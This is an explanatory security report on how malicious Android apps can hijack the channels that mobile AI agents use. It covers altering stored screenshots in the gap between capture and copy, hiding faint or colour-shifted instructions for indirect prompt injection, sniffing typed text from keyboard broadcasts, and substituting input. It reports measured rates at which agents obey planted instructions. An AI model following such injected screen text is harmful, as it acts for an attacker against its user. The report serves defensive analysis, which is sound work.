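# How other apps can intercept and manipulate the channels mobile AI agents use to control a phone

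## How AI agents operate Android phones and why other apps can reach their channels

A mobile agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a user's request by operating apps on a phone. If the user asks it to message a colleague, it opens the messaging app, finds the colleague, writes the text and presses send. Phone makers include agents on their phones, software companies offer them as apps to download, and research groups publish versions that run on a computer and control the phone.

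Every agent needs channels through which it receives the phone's state or sends the phone an action. Until recently Android had none built for this purpose, so developers repurposed a debugging tool, the services that let blind people operate a phone, and the messages that apps send one another. Other apps on the same phone can often reach these channels. Depending on the channel, they can read what passes through it, change it, or send something of their own.

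### One request, step by step

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered nine Android agents in *From Assistants to Adversaries*. They illustrated the usual sequence of steps with a request to tell John, over WeChat, to be on time for a 3 pm meeting. The agent first breaks the request into smaller tasks (open WeChat, find John, write the message, send it). It then has to find out what is on the screen.

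An agent can read the screen from a screenshot or from a structured description supplied by Android. With a screenshot, either text recognition and an icon detector pick out the labels and buttons, or a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, interprets the whole image at once. For a structured description, Android gives accessibility services an accessibility tree, which lists the on-screen elements and their text, and a PC can fetch a similar layout through Android's testing tools. The structured description is more exact. For example, the name field in WeChat's contact card has its own identifier, so an agent doesn't need to work out from pixels which text is the name. Some agents use both methods.

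The agent then sends the screen, the original request and a record of its earlier steps to the model, which commonly runs on a remote server. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes PC-driven agents whose software first draws numbered boxes around the buttons and text fields. The model can then give a reply as short as "tap element 3", which the agent converts into a touch at particular coordinates, a string of typed characters or a press of the back key. After each action, the agent captures the screen again and the model checks whether the step worked. This continues until the model marks the task complete, an error stops the run, or the agent reaches its maximum number of rounds.

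Makers of built-in assistants tend to favour hand-written scripts and use the model mainly to interpret the user's request, according to Wu and colleagues. Because the model decides less, a misleading message on the screen probably has less influence on these assistants, but the script still has to open the right app and tap the right spot.

In either design, the agent works from a copy of the screen that is slightly old by the time it acts. Security engineers call the interval between reading something and acting on it, during which it can change, a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. An app that alters the copy or puts something new on the screen during that interval can make the agent act in the wrong place, even if its decision was correct.

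### Three kinds of agent

Built-in assistants hold system privileges, so they can call internal interfaces that Android closes to downloaded apps. Wu and colleagues give Honor's YOYO Assistant and Vivo's Blue Heart Assistant as examples, and Zhang and colleagues add Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi. Google's Gemini joined this group with an automation feature, which the technology news site 9to5Google covered when Google announced it.

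An agent can also be an ordinary app, such as AutoGLM from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It has the same restrictions as a game or a torch app, so it can't see or operate anything outside itself by default. To do so, it asks the user to enable it as an accessibility service, which lets it read other apps' screens and act on them.

Some agent frameworks run on a PC and control the phone over the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool for sending commands to a phone and copying files from it. Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and Tencent's AppAgent work this way. Researchers and software testers are the natural users, but these projects are fairly well known. The five open-source frameworks that Zhang and colleagues attacked had more than 37,000 stars between them on the code-sharing site GitHub by January 2026.

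Wu and colleagues list how four anonymised commercial agents perform their taps. All four use accessibility services, and two also inject touches at the operating-system level. Those two are presumably built-in agents, since an ordinary app cannot inject touches this way. So a phone maker's assistant, despite its extra privileges, may share a channel with a downloaded app. The literature also uses similar terms for different groups of agents. Zhang and colleagues reserve "third-party agents" for software that connects from a PC, while Wu and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for apps installed on the phone, so a result about one group does not automatically apply to the other.

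### What Android normally keeps apart

Android's designers assumed that some apps would be hostile. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that the system gives each app its own user ID and process, and that the Linux kernel enforces the separation. By default, an app cannot interact with other apps or read their data, and it has limited access to the operating system. To escape this sandbox on a properly configured phone, an app generally has to compromise the kernel.

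Permissions open particular holes in the sandbox. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, part of Google's documentation for app makers, divides them by how an app obtains them:

- Android grants *normal* permissions automatically at installation, because they carry little risk.
- *Runtime* permissions cover things like location, contacts and the camera, and the user has to accept a prompt.
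- For *special* permissions the user goes to a separate settings page. Drawing over other apps is one of these. Such a window is an overlay, and Android's name for the permission is SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW.
- Android grants *signature* permissions only to an app that carries the same signing certificate as the app or system that defined the permission. No prompt exists for the user to accept, so an attacker cannot talk anyone into granting one.

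An agent fits badly into this scheme because it has to do things the sandbox exists to prevent, such as reading one app's screen and typing into another. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026), a survey of research on Android permissions, restates the principle of least privilege, that a program should run with only the privileges its work requires. A torch app needs few privileges, but it is hard to see how to limit those of an agent that should handle any request in any app.

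### The channels

ADB has a part that runs on the computer and a part that runs in the background on the phone. According to Android Developers' *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*, the user must find a settings menu that Android hides by default, turn on USB debugging, and accept the computer's cryptographic key on the unlocked phone. For a wireless connection, which Android has supported since version 11, the user pairs the two devices with a code. The computer can then run shell commands on the phone, copy files in either direction, open screens inside apps and send broadcasts. The permissions declared by Android's shell package give some idea of how much authority this involves. In Bayton's *com.android.shell*, an entry in a catalogue of Android system packages, the largest recorded version declares 627 permissions, 413 of them at signature or system level. The count is only a rough guide, because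 a package may not hold every permission it declares and phone makers ship different builds.

A malicious app on the phone may be able to reach what ADB commands leave behind, such as an image file that one command has written and another is about to retrieve, but being installed there does not give the app ADB's authority. Access is less restricted on the computer, where any ADB client can use the connection that the user approved.

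Google states in Android Developers' *AccessibilityService* that apps should use accessibility services only to assist people with disabilities. But a service can read window content, take screenshots of windows that do not hold protected content, draw overlays and send gestures to the touch screen. According to Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service*, it can also click buttons and scroll lists on the user's behalf, which is more or less what a mobile agent does.

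A malicious app can reach the screen through an accessibility service only after the user turns that service on in settings. Research papers often name BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE as the permission an attacker needs, which can mislead, because the developer of a service sets that requirement so that only Android itself can connect to it. Several services can be active at once, and Android notifies each one of all the events it has requested, so a hostile app can receive events alongside an agent. Criminals were already abusing accessibility services before agents existed. MITRE ATT&CK's *Input Injection*, a page in a public catalogue of attack techniques, records that the SharkBot malware simulates touches through accessibility services, stops apps from opening and gets past multi-factor login.

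Two channels depend on intents. An intent is a message by which one app asks the system or another app to do something, such as open a screen. An explicit intent specifies the component that should receive it, while an implicit intent describes the action and lets Android find a recipient. Agents that run on the phone mostly use intents to launch apps, so they don't have to return to the home screen and look for an icon. They may also use a deep link, an address that opens a particular screen inside an app. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute warns in its secure-coding rules that a malicious app can register for the same implicit intent as the intended app and start in its place. The malicious app may also gain useful information from the message, as in Wu and colleagues' example of a navigation link that contains both the starting address and the destination.

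A broadcast is an intent that Android delivers to every app registered to receive it, unless the sender restricts it. Apps use broadcasts to announce events, such as a finished download. Some agents also use them to pass typed text to a keyboard app, but the text is poorly protected by default. Android Developers' *Broadcasts overview* advises against putting sensitive information in an unrestricted broadcast, because any app can register and read it. Any app can also send a broadcast to a receiving app that doesn't limit its senders. Android has long had simple protections against both problems. A sender can name the package that should receive the message or require the receiver to hold a permission, and a receiver can require a permission of the sender. Since Android 8, the system no longer wakes apps built for that version or later to receive most unrestricted broadcasts, so an eavesdropping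 app generally has to be running already.

Shared storage is the part of the file system where apps keep photos, downloads and other files that more than one app may need. Several PC frameworks save each screenshot there before copying it to the computer. Since Android 10, apps have had only limited access to these files by default, though the Android Open Source Project describes a temporary opt-out for developers during the change. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker needs the WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE permission to alter a screenshot on versions before Android 10, and MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE from Android 11.

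System input injection creates touches and key presses that reach apps as though a user had made them. Built-in assistants use it directly, and PC frameworks use it through ADB. Any app could once inject input into its own windows. *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*, by Prabir Pradhan, describes his change to Android's source code that made all injection require a signature permission, which the system and the ADB shell hold but ordinary apps do not. A hostile app therefore cannot forge the agent's taps this way, but it may still be able to intercept them by placing an overlay where the tap will fall.

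AppFunctions is the only channel in the list that Google built for agents. An app's developer declares named functions, such as one that creates a calendar event from a title and a start time. Android indexes these functions, and an agent can look them up and call them without touching the screen. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* compares this to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. AppFunctions requires Android 16 or higher. An app can call its own functions freely, but it needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to find or call another app's functions. Android grants that permission only to authorised system assistants, so an independent agent from the app store cannot get it.

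| Channel | Original purpose | What agents do with it | Who else can reach it, and with what permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADB | Debugging apps from a computer | Capture the screen, copy files, send taps and text | Other ADB clients on a computer the user has approved; apps on the phone only through files or broadcasts that the commands produce |
| Accessibility services | Assisting people with disabilities | Read the accessibility tree, tap, type | Any other app that the user has turned on as an accessibility service |
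| Broadcasts | Announcing events to apps | Pass text to a keyboard app | Any app that registers for the broadcast; no permission unless the sender demands one |
| Shared storage | Files that several apps need | Hold screenshots on their way to the PC | Apps with WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE (before Android 10) or MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE (Android 11 and later) |
| Intents and deep links | Opening screens in other apps | Launch apps, jump to a screen | Any app that registers for the same implicit intent; no permission by default |
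| System input injection | Simulated input for the system and for testing | Tap and type | Only the system and the ADB shell (INJECT_EVENTS); an overlay can still catch a tap, with SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW |
| AppFunctions | Calls from agents to apps | Call a named function | Authorised system assistants with EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS |

### Misused channels and misleading screens

A misused channel is one designed for another purpose, such as debugging or accessibility, that an agent relies on to control the phone. Zhang and colleagues define the misused-channel attack surface as the one created when agents use ADB, accessibility services and broadcasts as their main route for control and communication. Other apps can then intercept what the agent observes or insert actions it did not choose. "Misused" refers to what the agent's developers do with the channel, which already carries things it should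 not before an attacker exploits it.

Zhang and colleagues insist that ADB itself has no flaw here and that the fault lies in turning a developer's tool into permanent infrastructure for ordinary users. This criticism seems fair for ADB and for broadcasts, where agent developers ignored a published warning, but a little harsh for the other channels. As the same paper observes, conventional apps take commands through buttons and menus and have no dedicated way to accept them from an agent. AppFunctions now provides one, but only for apps whose developers write the functions and only to callers that Google or the phone maker has authorised. In all other cases, agents must still use the older channels if they are to control an app at all.

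The paper distinguishes this from a *screen perception* attack surface, which concerns what the agent sees. A screenshot records things that people miss, including text at 2 or 3 percent opacity and pixels behind the display's rounded corners. An app can put instructions there that the model will read but the phone's owner will not. It can also show a convincing fake login page. In these attacks, the channel accurately transmits what is on the screen, but the content itself is deceptive.

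If an agent received its screenshots through a tamper-proof channel, an attack that rewrites the image file after capture would fail. Faint text on an overlay would still reach the agent because it really is on the display. The first kind of attack is easier to fix, since a developer can often replace an insecure channel in a few lines of code, while nobody has a complete way to make a model ignore misleading pixels.

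Some attacks are hard to classify as attacks on either the channel or the model's perception. Rewriting a screenshot is a channel attack, but it usually works through the model's perception by delivering an indirect prompt injection, in which the agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if the user had given them. A fully transparent overlay that catches a tap changes nothing the agent sees and diverts only the action. Wu and colleagues avoid this distinction by sorting attacks according to the layer they touch (the language model, the graphical interface or the Android system), and they count eleven types.

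### How an app borrows the agent's authority

Privilege escalation means that an app gets something done that its own permissions do not allow. With agents, this often happens through a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the attacker and that the attacker tricks into using it on their behalf.

Suppose a wallpaper app can change files in shared storage but can do little else, and it cannot send WeChat messages. While an agent is writing to John, the app alters the agent's saved screenshot to show a fake notice redirecting the message to another contact. The model follows the notice, and the agent taps that contact and sends the message. No permission check fails, because Android checks whether the agent is allowed to send taps, not whether another app influenced its choice of where to tap.

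Android had confused-deputy vulnerabilities before AI agents. The Android Open Source Project attributes those vulnerabilities to apps that left their files open to every other app, a form of sharing that Android 9 ended for newer apps. Agents add a deputy that has unusually broad authority and takes plain-language instructions from whatever it reads.

Some attacks on a channel work without a deputy. An app can register for a broadcast and receive the agent's typed text without tricking another app into acting for it. This is still privilege escalation, because reading what someone types into another app would normally require an accessibility service, and this app may hold no permissions.

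### The usual attacker, and the limits of the evidence

Researchers in this field mostly assume the same attacker. The user has installed a malicious app that looks harmless. The phone is not rooted, so Android's restrictions still deny apps full control of the system. The attacker cannot modify Android, the agent's code or the model behind it, and has no physical access to the phone. Zhang and colleagues also exclude attacks on the agent's supply chain and prompts tuned to defeat a particular model's safeguards. The malicious app may run in the background while the agent works.

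The permissions an attacking app needs affect how strongly a result counts against an agent's design. Of the four channel attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study, one needs no permission, one needs storage access, one needs an active accessibility service, and one depends on how the attacker delivers the text. An app with accessibility access can read the screen and press buttons even without an agent on the phone, as SharkBot does, so the agent adds relatively little danger. An app with no permissions that reads a password out of a broadcast can do so only because of the agent, which makes that result stronger evidence against the agent's design.

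Android malware research usually assumes that a malicious app is already on the phone, though Zhang and colleagues accept that people who use only carefully vetted app stores run less risk. Solanki and colleagues cite a 2018 Android security report in which 0.08 percent of devices that installed apps only from Google Play had a potentially harmful one. That figure is old, but with billions of Android phones in use, even such a small share would affect a large number of people.

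The published evidence is also mostly about Android, where the PC frameworks are the easiest to study because their source code is public. Zhang and colleagues caution that proprietary agents may have undocumented defences, and that built-in assistants and iOS both need separate analysis. iOS has a different privilege model and sandbox. For example, it gives ordinary apps no interface for drawing over other apps, which several Android attacks require. ADB is also specific to Android. Success rates measured on Android phones therefore don't show whether agents on iPhones have weak channels of their own.

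## Screenshots stored where other apps can change them

When a PC framework saves its screenshots in shared storage, an app that can write there may be able to alter an image before the PC copies it. The model would then plan its next action from the altered image.

### The study and its seven attacks

Zhang and colleagues wrote a malicious Android app of about 2,500 lines and tested it against five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They used two unrooted phones, a Google Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15, and controlled them from a Windows 11 laptop. Each framework ran with the model its documentation recommends, or a substitute if that model was no longer available (GPT-4o replaced GPT-4V, for instance). Because a model can respond differently to the same screen, the team ran each attack 20 times per framework.

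The seven attacks differ a good deal in what the malicious app needs:

| Attack | Permission or access needed | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Faint text on an overlay | Drawing over other apps | Insert instructions |
| Text behind rounded corners or the camera cutout | Drawing over other apps | Insert instructions |
| Fake login screen | Active accessibility service | Disrupt the task, capture a password |
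| Altering a stored screenshot | Write access to shared storage | Insert instructions |
| Receiving typed text from a broadcast | None | Steal data |
| Reading typed text through accessibility events | Active accessibility service | Steal passwords |
| Running a command on the controlling PC | Depends on how the attacker delivers the text | Run code |

Twenty trials can show that an attack works, but they give only a rough idea of how often. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86 percent. Zhang and colleagues accept this and present their trials as evidence of feasibility.

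### Two commands and the gap between them

Android's screenshot tool, screencap, runs on the phone. If the command from the PC includes a file name, screencap saves the image to that file on the phone, and a separate ADB command copies it to the PC. Android Developers' guide to ADB lists this method first, with an example that saves the image under /sdcard, the usual path to shared storage. The method is harmless for a developer who wants one picture of an app under test. Agent developers probably kept using it out of habit.

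The result is a TOCTOU gap of the original kind, which *Mind the Gap* (2026) traces to file systems and operating-system kernels. Shared storage, which the sandbox doesn't protect, caused similar problems before agents existed. In *Man-in-the-Disk*, Makkaveev (2018) found that Xiaomi's browser downloaded its own updates to shared storage, verified the file's checksum and then installed it as a separate step, so another app could replace the file after the check. A browser maker can fix this by moving the file to private storage before checking it against the known checksum. An agent can't check a screenshot this way because nobody knows in advance what the screen will show.

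Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on the PC between screencap finishing and the copy command starting, over 100 consecutive trials for each framework they timed. The gap ranged from 50 to 500 milliseconds and averaged about 210. Their malicious app checked for a new file every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, it would check 21 to 42 times in an average gap, 5 to 10 times in the shortest and 50 to 100 times in the longest.

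The average doesn't represent any one framework well. Mobile-Agent-v3 deliberately pauses for half a second between the two commands, which accounts for the top of the range. AppAgent and Open-AutoGLM don't pause, and their gaps of 50 to 100 milliseconds come from ordinary delays in the PC, the ADB connection and the phone's storage. The app can check between 5 and 20 times during those shorter gaps.

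After noticing the file, the app also has to decode the image, draw on it and save it again, and the paper doesn't report how long this takes. Fifty milliseconds could be barely enough for a full-screen image. Zhang and colleagues write that the app locks the file to delay the copying, but file locks on Linux, which Android is built on, normally stop only programs that check for them, and it is unclear whether ADB does. However, the real gap is a little longer than the measured one, because the phone finishes writing the file before the PC receives confirmation, and the copy command then takes a moment to reach the phone. The success rates are better evidence than these timings that the app usually has enough time.

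### Results by framework

In one version of the attack, the app drew a harmless sentence across the screenshot at 20 percent opacity. In another, it hid the WeChat icon in a blank white image. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the model extracted the sentence or identified the icon, so the altered file had to reach the PC in a form the model could read.

| Framework | Model in the trials | How it handles the screenshot | Successes |
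|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | GPT-4o | Numbered file in shared storage | 19/20 |
| AppAgentX | GPT-4o | Numbered file in shared storage | 20/20 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | Qwen3-VL | Same file name every time | 20/20 |
| Open-AutoGLM | AutoGLM-9B | Same file name every time | 20/20 |
| MobA | GPT-4o | Streams the image to the PC | Not affected |

Mobile-Agent-v3 and Open-AutoGLM reuse one file name at every step, and an attacker can find it in their public code. AppAgent and AppAgentX give each screenshot a new name containing a step number that rises by one. A malicious app that monitors the folder can roughly predict the next name after one screenshot. The attack missed once in 40 trials, which suggests that numbering offers no real protection. Random names would probably not help much either, since an app that can read the folder can detect new files whatever their names.

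According to Zhang and colleagues, the app writes a tampered image under the next numbered filename before the agent takes its next screenshot. But screencap overwrites any file of the same name, so the tampered image should disappear. Presumably the app still has to change the file after the capture, and predicting the name just helps it react sooner.

MobA uses the ADB command exec-out, which sends the image straight to the PC without leaving a file on the phone. Zhang and colleagues call MobA immune in one place, but elsewhere they say only that a shorter gap makes it harder to attack. "Immune" seems right for this attack, since there is no stored image to change.

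AppAgent and AppAgentX keep their screenshots in logs on the PC, where a user might later notice faint text. The team therefore also hid text in the image's colour channels without changing its brightness, because people notice small changes in colour less easily than changes in brightness. GPT-4o read this text every time, even when the colour values shifted by only one step on a scale of 0 to 255. AutoGLM-9B, a much smaller model, needed shifts of 11 to 15 steps in a single colour channel to read the text reliably. It would therefore be harder to attack the smaller model without leaving a visible trace.

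The Hacker News, a security news site, inspected the projects' public code on 17 July 2026, after the paper's publication, and found the same screenshot paths still there. Zhang told the site that the maintainers had not replied to the team's private reports, and that the team had no evidence of anyone using the attacks outside a controlled setting. AppAgent's storage location is a default that users can change in its settings file, *config.yaml*.

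### How hard the storage permission is to get

The test app targeted Android 15, so it needed the MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE permission (all-files access). According to Google's *Manage all files on a storage device*, the app has to send the user to a settings page to turn on "Allow access to manage all files". The app can then read and change everything in shared storage. Granting this permission takes more effort than accepting a pop-up, but a user who agrees has no particular reason to think of an agent's screenshots.

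Google Play is a bigger obstacle. Google's *Use of All files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* requires developers to declare why their app needs the permission and obtain approval, and the app's main purpose must normally depend on it. File managers, backup tools and antivirus apps can qualify, but apps that only need access to photos cannot. The hypothetical wallpaper app that redirected a message to John would probably fail this review, so an attacker would have to build a convincing file manager or distribute the app outside Google Play.

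According to the Android Open Source Project's *Scoped storage*, an app without all-files access can change another app's media files only with the user's direct consent. A consent prompt would ruin an attack that has a fraction of a second to work. But the app can still read other apps' media files if it has permission to read storage, so it might be able to copy an agent's screenshots. A series of screenshots showing someone's messages or bank account would be valuable to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether an app could copy them this way.

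The temporary opt-out for developers may offer a way round these limits. According to Google's *Storage updates in Android 11*, apps built for Android 10 can still use it when they run on Android 11. An attacker could build an app for Android 10 and request the older WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE permission, which gives no extra access to apps built for Android 11. Google Play has required new apps to target Android 16 since 31 August 2026, which blocks this route for them. Bayton's *Android minimum target SDK matrix* shows that, outside the store, even Android 17 installs apps built for Android 7. Google warns that malware often targets old versions to avoid newer protections. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, and the opt-out would need testing on the Android versions they used.

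The storage permission is therefore a serious barrier for people who install apps only from Google Play. It is weaker for people who install apps from elsewhere, and The Hacker News points out that Open-AutoGLM's setup guide already has users sideload a keyboard app. All-files access is dangerous even without an agent, because an app with it can read or destroy documents and photos.

### Reading an instruction and obeying it

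The sentence used in the trials, "This is a line of text", contains no instruction, so a model that extracts it has shown only that it can read the altered image. The 79 successes in 80 trials therefore measure how often the text reached the model. The share of tasks an attacker could hijack is probably lower.

The study's direct evidence that an agent obeyed a tampered screenshot is one run in which AppAgent followed typing instructions in the altered image, as part of a chain that reached the PC. In the same run, a faint on-screen notice contained an instruction to wait three seconds before the next capture. Zhang and colleagues say that this widened the gap between capturing the screenshot and copying it to several seconds. That seems doubtful, because the framework's code issues the two commands one after the other, with no decision by the model in between. Waiting would therefore delay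 the next capture without lengthening the gap.

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow text inserted into screenshots, under fairly similar conditions. The researchers added text to reviews, comments and messages in screenshots from ten apps, producing 1,111 altered images, and gave each image to five models with an ordinary task. The models took the attacker's intended action in 23 to 30 percent of cases, but the rate varied widely with the request. Prompts to wait, follow a link or do something similar succeeded up to 88 percent of the time, while attempts to redirect the agent to a different target in the same app succeeded 17 to 26 percent of the time. The researchers did not run the same tasks on clean screenshots, so some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes. But an app that can repaint the whole image has more freedom than the attacker in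 this experiment, and could, for example, erase the correct button.

Figures were higher in tests of whole tasks. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps, with instructions planted in content such as emails, web pages and files. The agents followed these instructions at least partly in 40.4 to 66.9 percent of the runs that reached the planted content, and fully in about 33 to 58 percent. The agents had no extra safety instructions, which may have raised these rates.

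More recent models can be much harder to fool. Claude Opus 5 resisted every injection in 129 browser scenarios, according to Anthropic results reported by The Decoder. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts. Neither test involved a phone agent receiving a falsified screenshot, and users of these frameworks may not be running such a model. AppAgent's settings file, for example, offers a choice between OpenAI and Qwen models.

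A tampering app also gets another chance with every screenshot. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. AppAgent allows up to 20 rounds per task by default, so one task could give an attacker about 20 tries. Even a low success rate per screenshot may therefore be too high for an agent that sends messages or makes payments.

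### Streaming the image, or comparing several

Direct streaming prevents this attack regardless of the model's behavior, because it leaves no image file in shared storage for another app to change. The necessary command appears just below the two-step example on Android Developers, and MobA shows that an agent can work this way. There seems to be no good reason for the other four frameworks not to adopt it.

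AppAgent's developers would also need to protect the XML file that the agent uses to locate buttons and text fields on the screen, which AppAgent's settings also place in /sdcard. If they streamed only the screenshot, an app with write access might still alter the XML file, and the agent could then tap the wrong place even if the model had chosen the right button. Zhang and colleagues did not test this variant, but the XML file is as exposed as the screenshot.

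As an alternative to streaming, Zhang and colleagues suggest taking several screenshots in quick succession and checking that they agree. This looks much weaker than streaming, because an app that can alter one file can probably alter the next few in the same way, and matching forgeries would pass the check. If each attempt succeeded independently 95 percent of the time, the app would forge all three screenshots in a set of three about 86 percent of the time.

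The comparison also has to tolerate harmless changes. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes a related check for agents on desktop computers. It lists blinking cursors, progress indicators and clocks among the things that should not trigger an alarm, and concludes that no single measure of difference meets all its requirements. A check loose enough to ignore an animation might also ignore a line of faint text. Comparing screens is more useful against changes to the live display after the agent sees it and before it taps, which streaming cannot prevent.

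## Typed text sent as a broadcast that other apps can receive

Three of the five frameworks that Zhang and colleagues tested send some or all of the text they type through an unrestricted broadcast, which an app can receive without holding any permission. A malicious app can read this text without the all-files access or good timing it would need to alter a screenshot.

### Why agents install a second keyboard

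ADB's built-in typing command simulates key presses. It handles only ASCII, a set of 128 characters that covers unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, so an agent that relies on it can't type Chinese characters, accented letters or emoji.

Many developers get around this with AdbKeyboard, an open-source keyboard app for automated testing. When it receives a broadcast containing text, it enters the text in the active field. The project's instructions, reproduced in codeKK's *ADBKeyBoard*, give the limits of ADB's typing command as the reason for the app. Interception matters more when an agent uses the keyboard than when a tester does, because the agent types its user's real messages instead of dummy text.

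Open-AutoGLM's users sideload an app called AdbKeyboard during setup. Zhipu AI's guide, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, lists Gmail, WhatsApp and Google Calendar among the apps the agent can then operate.

### Who else receives the text

Each broadcast carries an action name, which identifies the kind of message, and Android delivers it to the apps that have registered for that name. Action names are global, according to Android Developers, so any app can register for AdbKeyboard's names, which are published in the project's instructions. If another app does, both apps receive the text. AdbKeyboard still types it as usual, so neither the user nor the agent sees anything wrong.

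This weakness is much older than mobile agents. A secure-coding rule from Carnegie Mellon's SEI, *DRD03-J. Do not broadcast sensitive information using an implicit intent*, calls it intent sniffing and cites a 2014 guide to avoiding it.

Open-AutoGLM converts its text to Base64 before sending it, but this doesn't keep the text secret, because Base64 uses no key and anyone can reverse it with a standard function. Base64 rewrites data in a small set of ordinary characters so that it survives channels that mishandle other characters. The name Zoë, for example, becomes "Wm/Dqw==". AdbKeyboard's developers added the Base64 option because ADB's broadcast command seemed to stop accepting non-ASCII text around Android 8 and 9, according to the instructions on codeKK.

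### One calendar entry in five frameworks

Zhang and colleagues asked each agent to create a calendar event containing a non-ASCII name and an account number. They counted a trial as a success if their listening app captured the sensitive detail from the broadcast. The table shows each framework's typing method applied to a similar entry, "Pay Zoë Müller 20934417", alongside the study's results.

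| Framework | How it sends text | What a listening app would get from this entry | Successes in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-AutoGLM | Broadcasts everything | The whole entry | 20/20 |
| MobA | Broadcasts the whole string if any character is non-ASCII | The whole entry | 20/20 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | Broadcasts only unsupported characters, one at a time | "ë", then "ü" | 20/20 |
| AppAgent and AppAgentX | Use only ADB's typing command | Nothing | Not affected |

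The three scores are identical, but what leaks differs greatly. The Hacker News found in the public code that MobA checks the string as a whole, so a single accented letter exposes the account number too. An emoji, a euro sign or the curly apostrophes that language models often produce would have the same effect. MobA would keep the number out of the broadcast only if it typed the name and the number separately, for instance in different fields.

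Mobile-Agent-v3 sends digits through ADB's typing command, so its broadcasts can't have contained the account number. The detail captured in those 20 trials must have been the name or part of it. Presumably the name was in Chinese characters, which a listening app could collect one by one and reassemble. The name would reveal whom the user intends to pay, which is private but less useful to a thief than the account number.

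For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues' list of what an attacker could collect, which includes credentials, payment amounts and verification codes, applies much more to Open-AutoGLM than to the other two. A password or six-digit code is usually plain ASCII, and an agent usually types it alone in its own field. In that case, MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 would not broadcast it. These two frameworks expose little of what the agent types for someone who writes only in English, but most of it for someone who writes in Chinese.

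Open-AutoGLM, the most popular of the five with more than 25,000 GitHub stars, exposes the text it types in any language. According to Zhipu AI's guide, its model can hand control to the user at a login screen, which should keep some passwords out of the broadcast. But this works only if the model triggers the handover, and it may not if the user has already included the password in the request.

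AppAgent and AppAgentX avoid the problem because they use only ADB's typing command, which probably couldn't have entered the non-ASCII name correctly. A malicious accessibility service can still read their text, as it can read what an agent types by any method.

Twenty trials are better evidence here than they were for screenshots, because Android routinely delivers the text to every eligible receiver once the agent sends it. The malicious app's success doesn't depend on timing or on persuading a model to do anything, so one would expect it to receive the text in every trial.

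### Whether the listening app must already be running

One part of Zhang and colleagues' account doesn't fit Android's documentation. They write that the attacker declares a receiver in the malicious app's manifest, a file that lists the app's components. Android can start a closed app to deliver a broadcast to such a receiver. If that worked here, the malicious app could stay closed until the agent began to type.

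Android 8 largely stopped apps built for that version or later from receiving such broadcasts through receivers declared in their manifests, with some exceptions. Android Developers' *Implicit broadcast exceptions* doesn't list AdbKeyboard's broadcasts, and Zhang and colleagues built their test app for Android 15, so the restriction appears to apply. Android's delivery code, part of which appears in the Android Open Source Project's *Revert "BroadcastQueue"*, also suggests this. Where the background limits apply, the code skips a manifest receiver unless the broadcast names a package or component, requires a signature permission or carries a special flag. The Open-AutoGLM command that Zhang and colleagues reproduce sends a broadcast that meets none of these conditions.

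So a manifest receiver alone shouldn't have captured anything on their phones. Most likely, the test app also registered a receiver while it was running, which Android still allows for any broadcast. The study assumes that the malicious app runs in the background, and the same app had to be running to watch for screenshots. The 20/20 results are therefore believable, but the listening app has to be running when the agent types, which the description of the attack doesn't mention.

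This is a real obstacle for many apps. Android stops an app's background services several minutes after the user leaves it, as Android Developers explains, and may later close the app to free memory. Running a foreground service can keep an app active for longer, but requires a visible notification. Other apps are less restricted. For example, Android treats an app as being in the foreground while another foreground app is connected to its wallpaper service, so the hypothetical wallpaper app could be quite well placed to collect typed text if it supplied a live wallpaper.

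An attacker might also avoid the limit by building the app for Android 7, unless the user has changed the settings to extend it to apps built for older Android versions. As with the storage opt-out, this would work only for new apps from outside Google Play, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

### Sending text to the keyboard

AdbKeyboard is also designed to accept text from other apps. The instructions on codeKK say that commands can come from ADB or from "your Android Services/Apps". Other apps can also send it key presses, clear the active field, or trigger the keyboard's action button, such as Go.

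While AdbKeyboard is the selected keyboard and a text field is active, a malicious app could in principle replace what the agent has just typed. In the calendar example, it could substitute a different account number. AdbKeyboard would then be a confused deputy, using its ability to type into other apps on behalf of an app that lacks that ability. Zhang and colleagues tested only the interception of text, so this attack has no measured success rate. The agent might notice the change when it next captures the screen, if it checks the field before saving the entry.

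AdbKeyboard also lets ordinary apps get around Android's ban on input injection, because any app that knows the right action name can type through it. By contrast, a code change in e Foundation's copy of the stock Android keyboard shows that even the command to hide the keyboard works only for apps with a particular permission.

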